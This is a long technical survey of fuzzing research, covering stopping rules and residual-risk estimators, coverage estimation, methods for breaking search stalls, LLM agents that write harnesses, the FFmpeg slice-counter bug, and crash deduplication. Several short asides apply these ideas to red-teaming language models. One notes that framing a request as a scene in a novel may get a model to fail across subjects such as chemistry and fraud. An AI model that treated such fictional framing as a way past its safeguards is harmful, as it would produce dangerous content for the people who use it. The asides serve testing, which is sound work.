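*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program with a long, rarely used section. The hundredth input is the first to enter that section, and the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. In such cases it gives the expected number of new blocks per input, and a single lucky input can supply most of them.

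Their remedy is to count the inputs that contain at least one such block, instead of the blocks. In the example there are three, so the estimate is 3/100, or 0.03. They tested both versions with AFL++ on eight programs, first switching off its use of coverage so that every input came from the same source. To check each estimate, they ran the fuzzer for as many inputs again and counted how many of them reached a new block. One run on the font library FreeType gave these counts:

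| Time | Blocks seen exactly once | Inputs containing such a block | Later inputs that reached a new block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 6 hours | 254 | 51 | 47 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

Dividing any of these counts by the number of inputs gives a probability, so the second and third columns are directly comparable with the fourth. After 24 hours, the original estimate is about seven times too high and the corrected one is almost exact.

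The difference between the two estimates affects when a user stops fuzzing. For the database SQLite, the true chance of a discovery fell below one in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The corrected estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later, while the original had not reached it after 24 hours. The correction helped much less on small programs such as the image library libpng, where an input seldom reaches many new blocks at once.

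Both versions greatly overestimate the chance of finding a bug, because most new code contains none. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, the corrected estimate was on average about 40 to 350 times too high, and the original was about 125 to 3,600 times too high.

### When the fuzzer changes its own corpus

All of this assumes that the chance of producing a given input stays the same throughout the run. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates that assumption by design, because each seed it saves changes which inputs it is likely to produce next.

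The program from the previous section that crashes on "salt" shows the effect. The fuzzer changes one byte at a time, so it can't produce "salt" while its corpus holds only "0000". Once it has saved "sal0", 1 in 1,024 mutations of that seed crashes the program. The program hasn't changed, but the fuzzer will now probably crash it within seconds.

The saved seeds also distort the count of edges seen once. When the fuzzer first produces "s000", it has taken the edge beyond the first check once. It then saves the input and mutates it. About three quarters of the mutations keep the "s" and take the same edge again, so within a few tries no edge remains that the fuzzer has seen only once. Good–Turing then puts the chance of finding a new edge at zero, although each mutation of "s000" has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the next one.

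Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that in practice, estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers that do. They call this effect adaptive bias. If an engineer stops when such an estimate falls to the permitted level, the actual risk may take a run orders of magnitude longer to reach that level. In 2018, after running AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, Böhme had judged the bias reasonably low and found that it shrank as the runs went on.

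The 2021 work also proposed two kinds of estimator that account for the changing corpus. The "reset" estimator counts only branches seen exactly once since the fuzzer last added a seed, or since it added the last few seeds. The "mean local" estimator keeps separate records for each seed, estimates the chance that mutating that seed will lead to a discovery, and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed.

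Lee and Böhme later tested both on the same eight programs, this time with coverage guidance switched on, and added their own correction to the second.

| Estimator | Typical error after averaging over eight programs |
|---|---|
| Reset | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean local | About 70 times too high |
| Mean local, counting inputs instead of blocks | About 33 times too high |

The reset estimator was at least 100 times too low on every program, so it would lead users to stop far too early. The other two tend to be too high, which would lead users to keep fuzzing longer than necessary. This is partly because the fuzzer keeps adding seeds it has not yet mutated, and the estimator gives each one a high default value. The corrected version did best on SQLite, where it was about 2 times too high. On the compression library zlib it was about 600 times too high, which is too inaccurate to guide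 a decision.

A prompt search that learns from its own results would have the same bias. Once fictional scenes turn out to cause failures, the search will soon produce hundreds of failures of that kind, and few kinds will have only one example. The tester could set aside part of the budget for prompts drawn at random from a fixed source and apply Good–Turing to those alone. That estimate would be sound, but it would cover only the failures that random prompts find. A person or program deliberately trying to cause failures could find many more.

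### Estimating how much code is within reach

Some users would be content with a stopping rule based on recent progress instead of a probability. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when the fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. A rule like this limits the time spent on a run, but the user still won't know whether the fuzzer has covered 95% or 40% of the code it could ever reach.

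No general method can calculate exactly how much code is reachable. An analysis of which functions call which gives an upper limit, but some of that code may be impossible to reach with any input. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that an efficient way to calculate the exact total would also solve the problem of proving programs correct.

Ecologists estimate the total number of species from the rare ones, and fuzzing researchers have borrowed their formulas. To save work, they usually divide a run into intervals of, say, 15 minutes and count the intervals in which each branch appears. One widely used formula, Chao2, needs only the number of branches that appear in exactly one interval, $f_1$, and the number that appear in exactly two, $f_2$. It puts the number of unseen branches at roughly

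$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}.$$

If a fuzzer has covered 5,000 branches, of which 120 appeared in one interval and 60 in two, the formula gives 120 unseen branches and a total of 5,120.

Researchers seldom know the true total for a large program, so how far to trust such estimates is an open question. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, designed a test of 12 estimators on programs whose true totals are known. They plan to generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, with a record of which parts an input can reach. The programs are parsers, which read text according to a grammar, and each is built from a random grammar. The researchers deliberately include some unreachable code, because otherwise an estimator that always counted all code as reachable would score perfectly. They will fuzz each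 program 100 times for at least a day, and they expect the true total to fall within each estimator's 90% confidence interval.

A second test uses 32 real programs for which the true total is unknown. The choice of 15-minute intervals is arbitrary, so an estimate should stay about the same with intervals of five minutes or an hour. If it changes significantly, the estimator is unreliable whatever the true total is. A 2024 study cited by Liyanage and colleagues gives some reason to expect such changes. It used these estimators on a related problem, predicting how many artificial faults a set of tests could ever detect, and the estimates changed with the choice of sampling unit.

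Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test a stopping rule. Earlier evaluations found that the estimators tend to put the total too low, possibly because of adaptive bias. Under the proposed rule, the user keeps fuzzing until $f_1$ has fallen to the level of $f_2$, when coverage feedback should have little left to contribute, then estimates the total and continues until the fuzzer reaches it. To test whether the bias has gone by that point, the researchers will run AFL++ with and without coverage feedback and compare the estimates. They will also check the estimates against ten generated parsers.

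Both publications are registered reports, which set out hypotheses and methods before the experiments, and neither contains results. Until results exist, users have little basis for treating an estimated total as more than a rough guide. The mathematical argument for the stopping rule assumes that all branches are equally likely, which is not true of real programs. A thousand branches could be reachable only through a single comparison of four bytes at once, which no input has yet passed. The branches before that comparison could satisfy the rule while the fuzzer had no information about the ones after it.

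The rule may also take a long time to apply. Attanayake and colleagues allow for runs of up to two weeks, noting that in earlier work almost none of the real programs had clearly stopped gaining coverage after seven days.

### Whether coverage is a fair measure of progress

Even a perfect estimate of coverage would not show how well coverage predicts bugs. The weekday function from the first section is an extreme case. The inputs "#Monday" and "Monday" together cover every edge, so the chance of finding a new one is zero. The fuzzer has still missed the overflow because it has not yet tried "Wednesday", the input that triggers it.

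Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, measured the connection between coverage and bugs found. They ran each of 10 fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times for 23 hours, which produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped the reports into 409 apparent bugs, and two engineers then merged the remaining duplicates by hand, which left 235. Coverage and bugs rose together during a run, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means that they always rise in the same order. A high correlation is not very surprising, because both are running totals that can only go up.

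The fuzzer that covers the most code does not necessarily find the most bugs. When Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by branches covered and again by bugs found, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.50. They also compared pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, and the two measures usually gave different winners on 10–20% of the programs. Agreement was strong only when the differences in both branches and bugs, not branches alone, were significant at the strictest level tested.

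Longer runs did not bring the two measures closer together. Run length did affect the rankings themselves. The ranking after one hour agreed only moderately with the ranking after 23 hours, but the ranking after 12 hours agreed with it very strongly. A tester should therefore be wary of choosing between two search methods based on their first hour, when both are still collecting easy finds.

The relation between late coverage and late bugs matters more than the rankings for deciding when to stop. The fuzzers covered most of the branches they would reach in 23 hours within the first 15 minutes, partly because the starting files reached so much of the code. After that, small gains in coverage came with large percentage gains in bugs. Böhme and colleagues also cite an earlier study of random testing by Wei and colleagues, in which more than half of the bugs were found in the last two thirds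 of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

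## Restarting progress after a stall

A search can stall because the fuzzer never reaches the code that contains the remaining bugs, or because it reaches that code but never with the values needed to trigger them. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) measured how often each happens. They put 118 previously fixed bugs back into seven open-source programs and libraries, then ran seven fuzzers on them for 24 hours at a time. The fuzzers triggered 43 of the bugs, reached another 31 without triggering them, and never reached the other 44.

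Covering more code could help with the 44 unreached bugs, but it may do nothing for the 31 in code the fuzzers have already covered.

### Checks that need several bytes at once

The "salt" program from the earlier examples would be much harder to crash if it compared all four letters at once, because a partly correct guess would then take no new edge:

```c
if (memcmp(input, "salt", 4) == 0)
    abort();
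```

The check becomes easy again if the fuzzer can detect a partial match. A compiler can split the comparison into four, each with its own edge, which brings the search back to about 4,096 tries. The fuzzer honggfuzz gets similar information by replacing the standard comparison functions with versions that report progress towards a match.

The number of tries saved grows quickly with the length of the value. *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)* (Hazimeh, 2024) points out that every PNG image begins with the same eight bytes, and that a fuzzer picking bytes at random has a 1 in $2^{64}$ chance of producing them. At 1,000 runs a second, producing them would take more than 500 million years. A fuzzer that could match one byte at a time, as in the "salt" example, would need $8 \times (8 \times 256) = 16{,}384$ tries, or about 16 seconds.

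An older benchmark, LAVA-M, shows how much this can matter. It contains artificial bugs, each behind a comparison with one specific value. Hazimeh and colleagues ran their seven fuzzers on the LAVA-M program with the most bugs. AFL++ found 819 and honggfuzz found 750, while the other five found one each. Real bugs are more varied, and on Magma, AFL++ did about as well as AFL on most targets. Honggfuzz was among the best on four of the seven targets, which Hazimeh and colleagues attribute to its comparison functions. But it also ran the targets at least three times as fast as the AFL-based fuzzers, so the results don't show how much of its lead came from each.

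Some conditions cannot be split into separate checks on each byte. Suppose a program continues only if $3x + 7 = 1{,}000$, where $x$ is a number in the input. A constraint solver can find $x$ directly. A tool runs the program on an ordinary input, treats the input's bytes as unknowns, and records each condition the program tests as an equation. The solver then looks for values that would make the program take the other branch, here $x = 331$.

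This analysis is slow, so most tools that use it leave most of the search to a fuzzer. Klees and colleagues cite a 24-hour comparison in which AFL found 68 bugs and a tool that relied on solving alone found 16. They say Driller, which combines the two, calls the solver only occasionally, for conditions that are hard to satisfy by guessing. SymCC-AFL, a fuzzer of this type included in Magma, consistently triggered a bug in the image library libpng that requires a section labelled "eXIF", which most of the AFL-based fuzzers had difficulty producing. But it failed to reach nine bugs that other fuzzers reached, more than any of its competitors.

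Removing a check is sometimes easier than finding an input that passes it. Many file formats include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file, and almost any mutation makes it wrong. The procedure in GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* therefore begins by removing checksum checks from the copy of the program under test.

### Code that no input can reach

A library does not run on its own, so someone has to write a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to some of the library's functions. Mutation cannot reach a function that the harness never calls, directly or indirectly.

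In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub reported 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the library that many Linux desktops use to play media files. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing it for seven years, but with only two harnesses, which covered about 19% of the code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

Fuzzing can also leave gaps when coverage looks respectable. The PDF library Poppler had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also came with a library for DjVu, an older document format, but the OSS-Fuzz build left that library out. GitHub's researcher found a critical vulnerability in it, and a colleague turned the vulnerability into an attack that only required the victim to open a file. In the image library Exiv2, researchers had focused more on the code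 that reads files than on the code that writes them.

GitHub's remedy is to read the coverage report, write harnesses or seeds for whatever is missing, and repeat until coverage passes 90%. A good seed can make a solver unnecessary, since any valid PNG already begins with the right eight bytes. But all of this takes expert time.

### Language models that write generators and run campaigns

Researchers have begun to give this work to language models. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) tested whether a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) could write input generators, which are programs that produce inputs in the right format.

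One of the targets was a compiler for a subset of Python. To reach one of its checks, an input must define a class that redefines an inherited method with different types. Random mutations will almost never produce such a program, but a generator can build one deliberately. The agent reads the compiler's source code, writes a generator, runs it, and receives a report on which conditions the inputs satisfied. In one case, 822 inputs reached a check on the "+" operator, but only 24 took the branch that led to most of the code behind it, so this was an obvious place for the agent to improve its generator.

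The agents' generators covered more branches than human-written ones on six of seven Java libraries, and the difference was statistically significant on four. The average improvement was 11–21%. Adding coverage-guided mutation significantly improved the coverage of every human-written generator, but it typically improved that of the agents' generators by less than 3%, which was not significant. An agent that has read the code can apparently do in advance much of what feedback would otherwise do during the search. However, these results measure coverage, and a generator built around what the agent expects the program to do might avoid the strange inputs that expose bugs.

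*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to run the whole fuzzing campaign, from compiling the library to judging the crashes. In its example from the compression library zlib, mutating the input could not end the stall because the harness called `deflate`, which compresses data, but never called the function that attaches an optional file header. `deflate` therefore skipped the code that handles headers, whatever bytes the fuzzer supplied. FuzzAgent finds the branch that no run has taken, works out which other function would make a run take it, and writes a harness that calls the functions in the right order.

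FuzzAgent ran on 20 C and C++ libraries without human help, and model fees averaged $3.17 per library. It covered 45.1% more branches than OSS-Fuzz and found 102 new bugs, 90 of which the libraries' developers have acknowledged or fixed.

New harnesses introduce a new kind of false alarm, a crash caused by a mistake in the harness. In one case, a harness reserved memory for one image layout but specified a different layout when it called the library. The library read past the end of the memory, and the sanitizer reported what looked like a bug deep inside the library. FuzzAgent checks the values the program held at the time of the crash, and 102 of its 128 reported bugs (80%) were real. PromeFuzz, an earlier system, judged crashes mainly from stack traces and summaries of the library's functions, and 0.32% of its reported bugs were real.

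### Starting from somewhere else

A user whose search has stalled can also change the starting files without changing the harness. Klees and colleagues tested how much the starting files matter by fuzzing the same programs from an empty file and from one small valid file. The table gives the median number of crashes after 24 hours.

| Program and fuzzer | Empty file | One valid file |
|---|---|---|
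| FFmpeg (video), AFL with coverage feedback off | 0 | 5,000 |
| FFmpeg, AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| nm (lists symbols in compiled code), AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm, AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| cxxfilt (decodes C++ names), AFL | 540.5 | 572.5 |

AFL found far more crashes in FFmpeg and nm when it started from an empty file than from a valid one, contrary to the usual advice to start with small, valid files. Without coverage feedback, the valid file produced more crashes in FFmpeg. The choice of valid file also mattered, as AFL found about 100 crashes in FFmpeg when it started from one video and fewer than five from another. On nm, AFLFast found many more crashes than AFL from the empty file, but from the valid file AFLFast found 24 and AFL found 23.

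These figures count crashes that differ in coverage, and Klees and colleagues warn that the differences might shrink if the figures counted bugs instead. They could count bugs for cxxfilt, because later fixes to the program let them assign its crashes to nine bugs. Every run found the same three bugs, and no run found more than five of the other six.

This suggests that a run can get stuck because of chance events early in the search. Klees and colleagues proposed borrowing a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles: discard some of the search's progress at random moments and start again from the original seed. They left open what progress the fuzzer should keep.

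A fuzzer's progress can depend on which inputs it happens to try first. The weekday function from the first section overflows when its input has nine or more letters. "Monday" and "Thursday" take the same edges, so a fuzzer that tries "Monday" first will discard "Thursday", even though "Thursday" is only one letter short of a crash and "Monday" is three short. If the fuzzer starts again, it might try "Thursday" first and keep it.

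*Novelty Not Found* (2025) calls this problem "input shadowing" and tests restarts as a remedy. Separate runs on the same program covered much the same code but executed parts of it with very different frequencies. On 15 programs, restarting the fuzzer raised coverage on average, exposed more bugs and triggered them more reliably. In a thesis presenting the same remedy for fuzzers such as AFL++, Schiller (2026) argues that small changes like this can outperform increasingly complex algorithms. Restarts also waste fairly little time, since fuzzers make most of their coverage gains early.

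Another option is to run different fuzzers. Adding machines that run the same fuzzer brings rapidly diminishing returns, as the experiments on the exponential effort needed to find bugs showed. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year, because the chance of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the program. After a sophisticated fuzzer has run for millions of iterations and stopped finding anything, someone often writes a new one in a few lines of Python and finds many more bugs.

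That argument rests on experience, not an experiment, but Magma offers some support. Its seven fuzzers together triggered 43 bugs in 24-hour runs, while no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. This comparison favours the group, which used seven times as much computing time. The week-long runs are more persuasive. Honggfuzz was faster on the first day, but over the next six days MOPT-AFL, a version of AFL that chooses its mutations differently, triggered 11 more bugs, none of which Honggfuzz triggered during the week.

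None of these methods needs code coverage. Someone searching for prompts that make a language model fail can restart from a different set of prompts, or run several search methods side by side, without knowing what happens inside the model.

### Reaching a bug without triggering it

Magma can distinguish bugs that a fuzzer reached from bugs it triggered because its authors placed a small check just before each one. In the weekday function, the check would look like this:

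```c
record(1, strlen(input) > 8);   // bug 1: reached; triggered if true
strcpy(weekday, input);
```

Any input that gets this far, such as "Monday", reaches bug 1, but only an input with more than eight letters, such as "Wednesday", triggers it. Once an input triggers a bug, Magma ignores later checks in that run because the program's memory may no longer be reliable.

The fuzzers triggered only the three easiest bugs on first reaching them. Every fuzzer reached one of the bugs in OpenSSL within ten seconds, but some took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. Of the 43 bugs the fuzzers triggered, 19 took more than 20 hours on average. Some of the 31 bugs they reached but did not trigger may be impossible to trigger, because other parts of the programs have changed since developers first fixed those bugs. Hazimeh and colleagues had triggering inputs for only 54 of the 118 bugs.

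The harness also affects this kind of stall. For one bug in the image library libtiff, the fuzzers reached the faulty code fairly quickly through both an ordinary command-line program and a harness designed for fuzzing, but all of them triggered the bug sooner through the harness.

### Feedback about values and state

Magma implements its checks without an `if`, because an `if` would add a branch and a coverage-guided fuzzer would keep any input that took it. The benchmark would then guide fuzzers towards its own bugs.

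Testers can create the same effect on purpose. In an example from GitHub, a web server divides by 4,312 minus a number called `padding`, which the client supplies. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without finding anything, because the program fails only when `padding` is exactly 4,312, which makes the divisor zero. GitHub suggests tracking "value coverage", which means adding code that takes a different branch for each range of values, so that a new range counts as a discovery.

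If `padding` occupies two bytes, random guessing would take 65,536 tries on average. If the added code sorts the values into 256 ranges of 256 each, the fuzzer will save an input for each range it reaches, including one whose value is between 4,096 and 4,351. That input already has the correct first byte, and one in 256 random changes to its second byte will trigger the bug. The method can add 256 seeds for a single variable. GitHub therefore recommends it only for variables that the input controls directly and that feed into risky operations, and choosing these variables takes experience.

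A solver can help here as well. One of Magma's bugs in libpng occurs when the program divides by a number it has calculated from the width of an image. For an ordinary colour image, the number is three times the width plus one. The program does this calculation with 32-bit numbers, which return to zero on reaching $2^{32}$, and one width makes that happen exactly:

$$3 \times 1{,}431{,}655{,}765 + 1 = 2^{32}.$$

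This width appears nowhere in the program, so splitting comparisons would not reveal it. Only three of the seven fuzzers triggered the bug, and SymCC-AFL, the one with a solver, was the fastest.

Other failures depend on what the program did earlier. GitHub describes a program that passes its data through a series of plugins, each of which changes some shared variables. Running the plugins in a different order can take the same edges but leave the program in a very different state. AFL++ can optionally record each edge together with the last few blocks, or with the functions that were active at the time. This extra context makes more runs look new, but that does not always help. Fioraldi and colleagues found that in many cases plain edge coverage outperformed even AFL's version, which also counts how often each edge is taken.

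Tango, a fuzzer from Hazimeh's thesis, tries to infer the program's current state and uses it to guide the search. It found bugs that earlier testing had missed. According to Hazimeh, fuzzers that rely only on coverage could spend more than 80% of their time repeating work when testing programs with many internal states, such as language parsers and video games.

### The FFmpeg bug

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library used by much of the world's video software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. A video decoder can run the same line many times for one file, so the tools may have tested far fewer than five million files.

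*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the bug, which is in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into small squares and groups the squares into slices. When FFmpeg decodes a square, it sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring square, but only if both belong to the same slice. To check this, it looks up each square's slice number in a table and compares the two.

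The table's entries have 16 bits, so they can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, which is meant to indicate that no slice owns that position. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. For a square at the left edge of the frame, whose neighbour doesn't exist, the comparison works like this:

| Slice of the current square | Entry for the missing neighbour | FFmpeg's conclusion |
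|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65,535 | Different slice, so ignore it |
| 65,534 | 65,535 | Different slice, so ignore it |
| 65,535 | 65,535 | Same slice, so use it |

In the last case FFmpeg treats the missing square as real, writes outside the memory it has reserved, and crashes. This requires a frame with 65,536 slices, because the numbering starts at zero. Ordinary videos have a handful per frame. The marker 65,535 dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

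Edge coverage gives a fuzzer almost no help in finding this, because a frame with 10,000 slices takes the same edges as a frame with 10. AFL also counts how often each edge is taken, but it groups all counts of 128 or more together, so it wouldn't favor 10,000 slices over 200. Value coverage on the slice counter could have distinguished them, but someone would have had to pick that variable out of a very large program.

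File size is another obstacle. According to GitHub, AFL usually limits inputs to 1 MB, which would leave about 16 bytes for each of the 65,536 slices. Some bugs cannot be triggered within fuzzers' usual limits on input size or running time. One in the XML library libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 GB. Another, in Poppler, requires incrementing a counter $2^{32}$ times. The program that demonstrated it took 12 hours to run, while fuzzers usually stop each run in well under a second.

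Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview FFmpeg's source code, a way to run the program, and a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, and builds an input to test the guess. AddressSanitizer, the same oracle the fuzzers used, then confirms whether the error is real. Because the model chose its inputs by reasoning about the code, it did not have to approach 65,536 slices step by step.

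The bug is a striking example, but Carlini and colleagues selected it from several hundred runs of the model on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000 and found several other vulnerabilities. They did not give a fuzzer the same budget for comparison. They judge that this bug would be hard to exploit, since it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. FFmpeg's developers accepted that the problem was real, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they thanked Anthropic for sending working patches.

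### One file per agent

Hundreds of copies of the same model with the same prompt could easily report the same bug hundreds of times. To make this less likely, Carlini and colleagues asked each agent to focus on a different file. They first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, and one that processed raw data from the internet might get a 5. The agents then worked through the files from the highest rating down.

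AFL avoids repeats by comparing each run with earlier ones, so it needs a measure of what counts as new. Dividing the search among agents in advance takes only a list of places to look, and it works even if nobody can measure coverage and the agents don't share their results. It also ensures that the agents look at files they might neglect if they chose where to look, at least until the money runs out.

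It is unclear how much dividing the files among agents helped, because Carlini and colleagues do not report a search without it. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, so most runs ended without a new one. Two agents could also report the same bug if it involved both their files.

Someone testing a language model could divide the work similarly, for example by giving each searcher a different subject, such as chemistry, fraud or computer security. A program already comes divided into files, with each line of code in exactly one of them, but the tester has to invent the subjects, and the model's failures may not follow them. If presenting a request as a scene in a novel works for chemistry, it may also work for fraud and computer security, and every searcher could find the same trick. A failure that appears only late in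 a long task might not belong to any of the subjects, in which case no searcher would be looking for it.

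## Counting bugs by crash signature

Identifying bugs by their fixes works only after someone has written them. Until then, fuzzers label each crash using information recorded during the run, and count crashes with the same label as one bug.

Fuzzing researchers commonly label crashes with a coverage profile or a stack hash. A coverage profile records which edges the program took on the crashing input, and a stack hash condenses the function calls that were active when the program crashed. Of the 32 fuzzing papers Klees and colleagues surveyed, seven counted crashes by coverage profile and seven by stack hash.

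### Coverage profiles

AFL saves a crashing input if the run took an edge that no earlier crash took. According to AFL's technical notes, it also counts a crash as unique if the run missed an edge that every earlier crash took.

In the weekday function from the first section, "#Wednesday" and "Wednesday" reach the same overflow by different edges, so AFL reports two unique crashes for one bug.

Coverage profiles can also count two bugs as one. Suppose block C also copied the name of a month from the input into a second array without checking the name's length. An input that overflowed the month array would take the same edges as one that overflowed the weekday array. AFL would save whichever came first and discard the other.

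AFL's notes say that the count can be inflated early in a run but describe the effect as strongly self-limiting. A run can report at most one more unique crash than the program has edges. After the first crash, every edge has been taken by either all crashes so far or none. Each later unique crash moves at least one edge out of these two groups, and an edge that leaves cannot return. For a program with 5,000 edges, the limit is 5,001 unique crashes, regardless of how many bugs it has.

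### Stack hashes

Each active function call in a stack trace is called a frame. To compute a stack hash, a tool condenses the frames nearest the crash, usually three to five, into a short code that it can compare quickly with those from other crashes.

Tools differ in what they take from each frame. *Dynamic Test Generation to Find Integer Bugs in x86 Binary Linux Programs* (Molnar, Li and Wagner, 2009) describes a "fuzzy stack hash". According to the security researcher argp's *Paper notes*, it uses the function's name, the name of the compiled file that contains it, and the line number without its last digit. A crash on line 1931 therefore gets the same label as one on line 1938. Small edits to the program usually leave the label unchanged, although an edit that moves the crash from line 1939 to line 1940 changes it.

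The number of frames determines whether the hash tends to split bugs or merge them. This program has one bug and two routes to it:

```c
void show(char *s)      { putchar(s[0]); }       // the crash happens here
void layout(char *s)    { show(s); }
void title(char *s)     { free(s); layout(s); }  // bug: frees the text too early
void from_file(char *s) { title(s); }
void from_web(char *s)  { title(s); }
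```

`main` calls `from_file` or `from_web`, depending on the input, and both call `title`. `title` calls `free` on the text before it calls `layout`, so `show` reads the freed memory and AddressSanitizer stops the program. Swapping the two calls in `title` fixes the bug. Starting from the crash, the stack frames are `show`, `layout`, `title`, `from_file` or `from_web`, and `main`.

In a second program, the developer has made the same mistake in two functions and has to fix each one separately:

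```c
void title(char *s)     { free(s); layout(s); }  // bug 1
void author(char *s)    { free(s); layout(s); }  // bug 2
void from_file(char *s) { title(s); }
void from_web(char *s)  { author(s); }
```

| Label | First program (one bug) | Second program (two bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack hash, 2 frames | 1 group | 1 group (merges two bugs) |
| Stack hash, 3 frames | 1 group | 2 groups |
| Stack hash, 5 frames | 2 groups (splits one bug) | 2 groups |
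| Coverage profile | 2 groups (splits one bug) | 2 groups |

Three frames happen to work for both programs. If `show` called one more function to do the printing, `title` and `author` would move to the fourth frame, and a three-frame signature would count their bugs as one. The number of frames has to be set before anyone knows how far the mistake is from the crash.

Insinuator's *How Fuzzers Decide if a Crash is Unique* ran AFL++ and honggfuzz, which uses stack hashes, on two small programs. In the first, the main function called one faulty function from ten different places. Both fuzzers reported ten unique crashes. The function names on the stack were the same every time, but honggfuzz's hashes differed because the calls came from different addresses. In the second program, ten routes led to a function that freed some memory, and the main function then freed the same memory again on its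 last line. AFL++ again reported ten unique crashes, but honggfuzz reported one, because all the routes had rejoined before the crash and the stack was always the same.

AFL's notes give a similar reason for not using stack hashes: a program may reach one fault by many paths, especially if its functions call themselves. They also argue against the simplest label, the address where the program crashed, because many unrelated bugs crash inside the same few library functions, such as `strcpy`, and would be grouped together.

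### Nine bugs in cxxfilt

To measure how accurate these labels are, Klees and colleagues needed crashes they could match to bugs using the bugs' fixes. They used an old version of the name decoder cxxfilt, whose developers had since spent years fixing bugs. Their AFL and AFLFast runs on it had produced 57,142 crashing inputs, each counted as unique within its run by coverage profile.

Klees and colleagues found every later change to the source files that go into cxxfilt and built the program after each one, which gave them 812 versions. They ran every input on every version, about 46 million runs in all. If an input crashed every version before a certain change and ran normally after it, they attributed the input to the bug that change fixed.

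A crash can disappear without anyone fixing the bug. For example, a program that reads past the end of an array crashes only if the memory there is inaccessible, and an unrelated change may put readable data there. Klees and colleagues therefore compiled each version with AddressSanitizer and a sanitizer for undefined behaviour, and counted any error report as a crash.

One change can also fix several bugs at once, so Klees and colleagues read every change that had stopped a crash and judged whether it contained more than one fix. They found only one that did. It had imported a batch of work from another copy of the code, and they split it into five fixes.

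They ended up with nine bugs. For each one, the table shows how many inputs triggered it, how many different three-frame stack hashes those inputs had, and how many of those hashes also appeared on crashes not caused by that bug.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
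| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Klees and colleagues calculated that coverage profiles overcounted the bugs by a factor of about 6,300 and stack hashes by a factor of 66. Stack hashes worked perfectly for bug H, where all 568 inputs had the same hash, but badly for bug B, which would have been counted as 362 bugs.

These ratios combine all the runs, but AFL judges uniqueness within each run, so the same kind of crash could be counted many times. The inflation is lower within a single run. With a median of roughly 550 unique crashes and three to eight bugs per run, AFL typically overcounted by a factor of about 70 to 180.

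The count of nine is not certain either. Another 98 inputs still crashed the newest version, so Klees and colleagues had no fixes from which to identify the bugs behind them. They left four more inputs unassigned because these stopped crashing the program after changes with no visible connection to the crash. They may also have missed a change that fixed two bugs. None of this would alter the result much, since even if there were 20 bugs, coverage profiles would be wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

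### Why merging is the more dangerous error

Deduplication tools save time by letting people look at one input per group. The code for Centipede, a fuzzer in Google's FuzzTest project, returns a single crash for each signature, "selected arbitrarily". If a tool splits one bug across several groups, someone wastes time opening the same bug repeatedly, but if it merges two bugs into one group, nobody may ever see one of them.

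In the cxxfilt experiment, about 16% of stack hashes belonged to more than one bug. This did little harm for most bugs, because they also had hashes of their own. But only two inputs revealed bug G, and both had hashes that also appeared on other crashes, so deduplication would probably have discarded both inputs. For example, if 1,000 inputs from a common bug had one of those hashes, a tool that kept one input per hash at random would keep the bug G input about once in a thousand times.

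When different bugs share a crash signature, rare bugs are the most likely to be missed. A bug with thousands of crashing inputs usually reaches the crash by several routes, so it is more likely to produce at least one signature of its own than a bug with only two crashing inputs.

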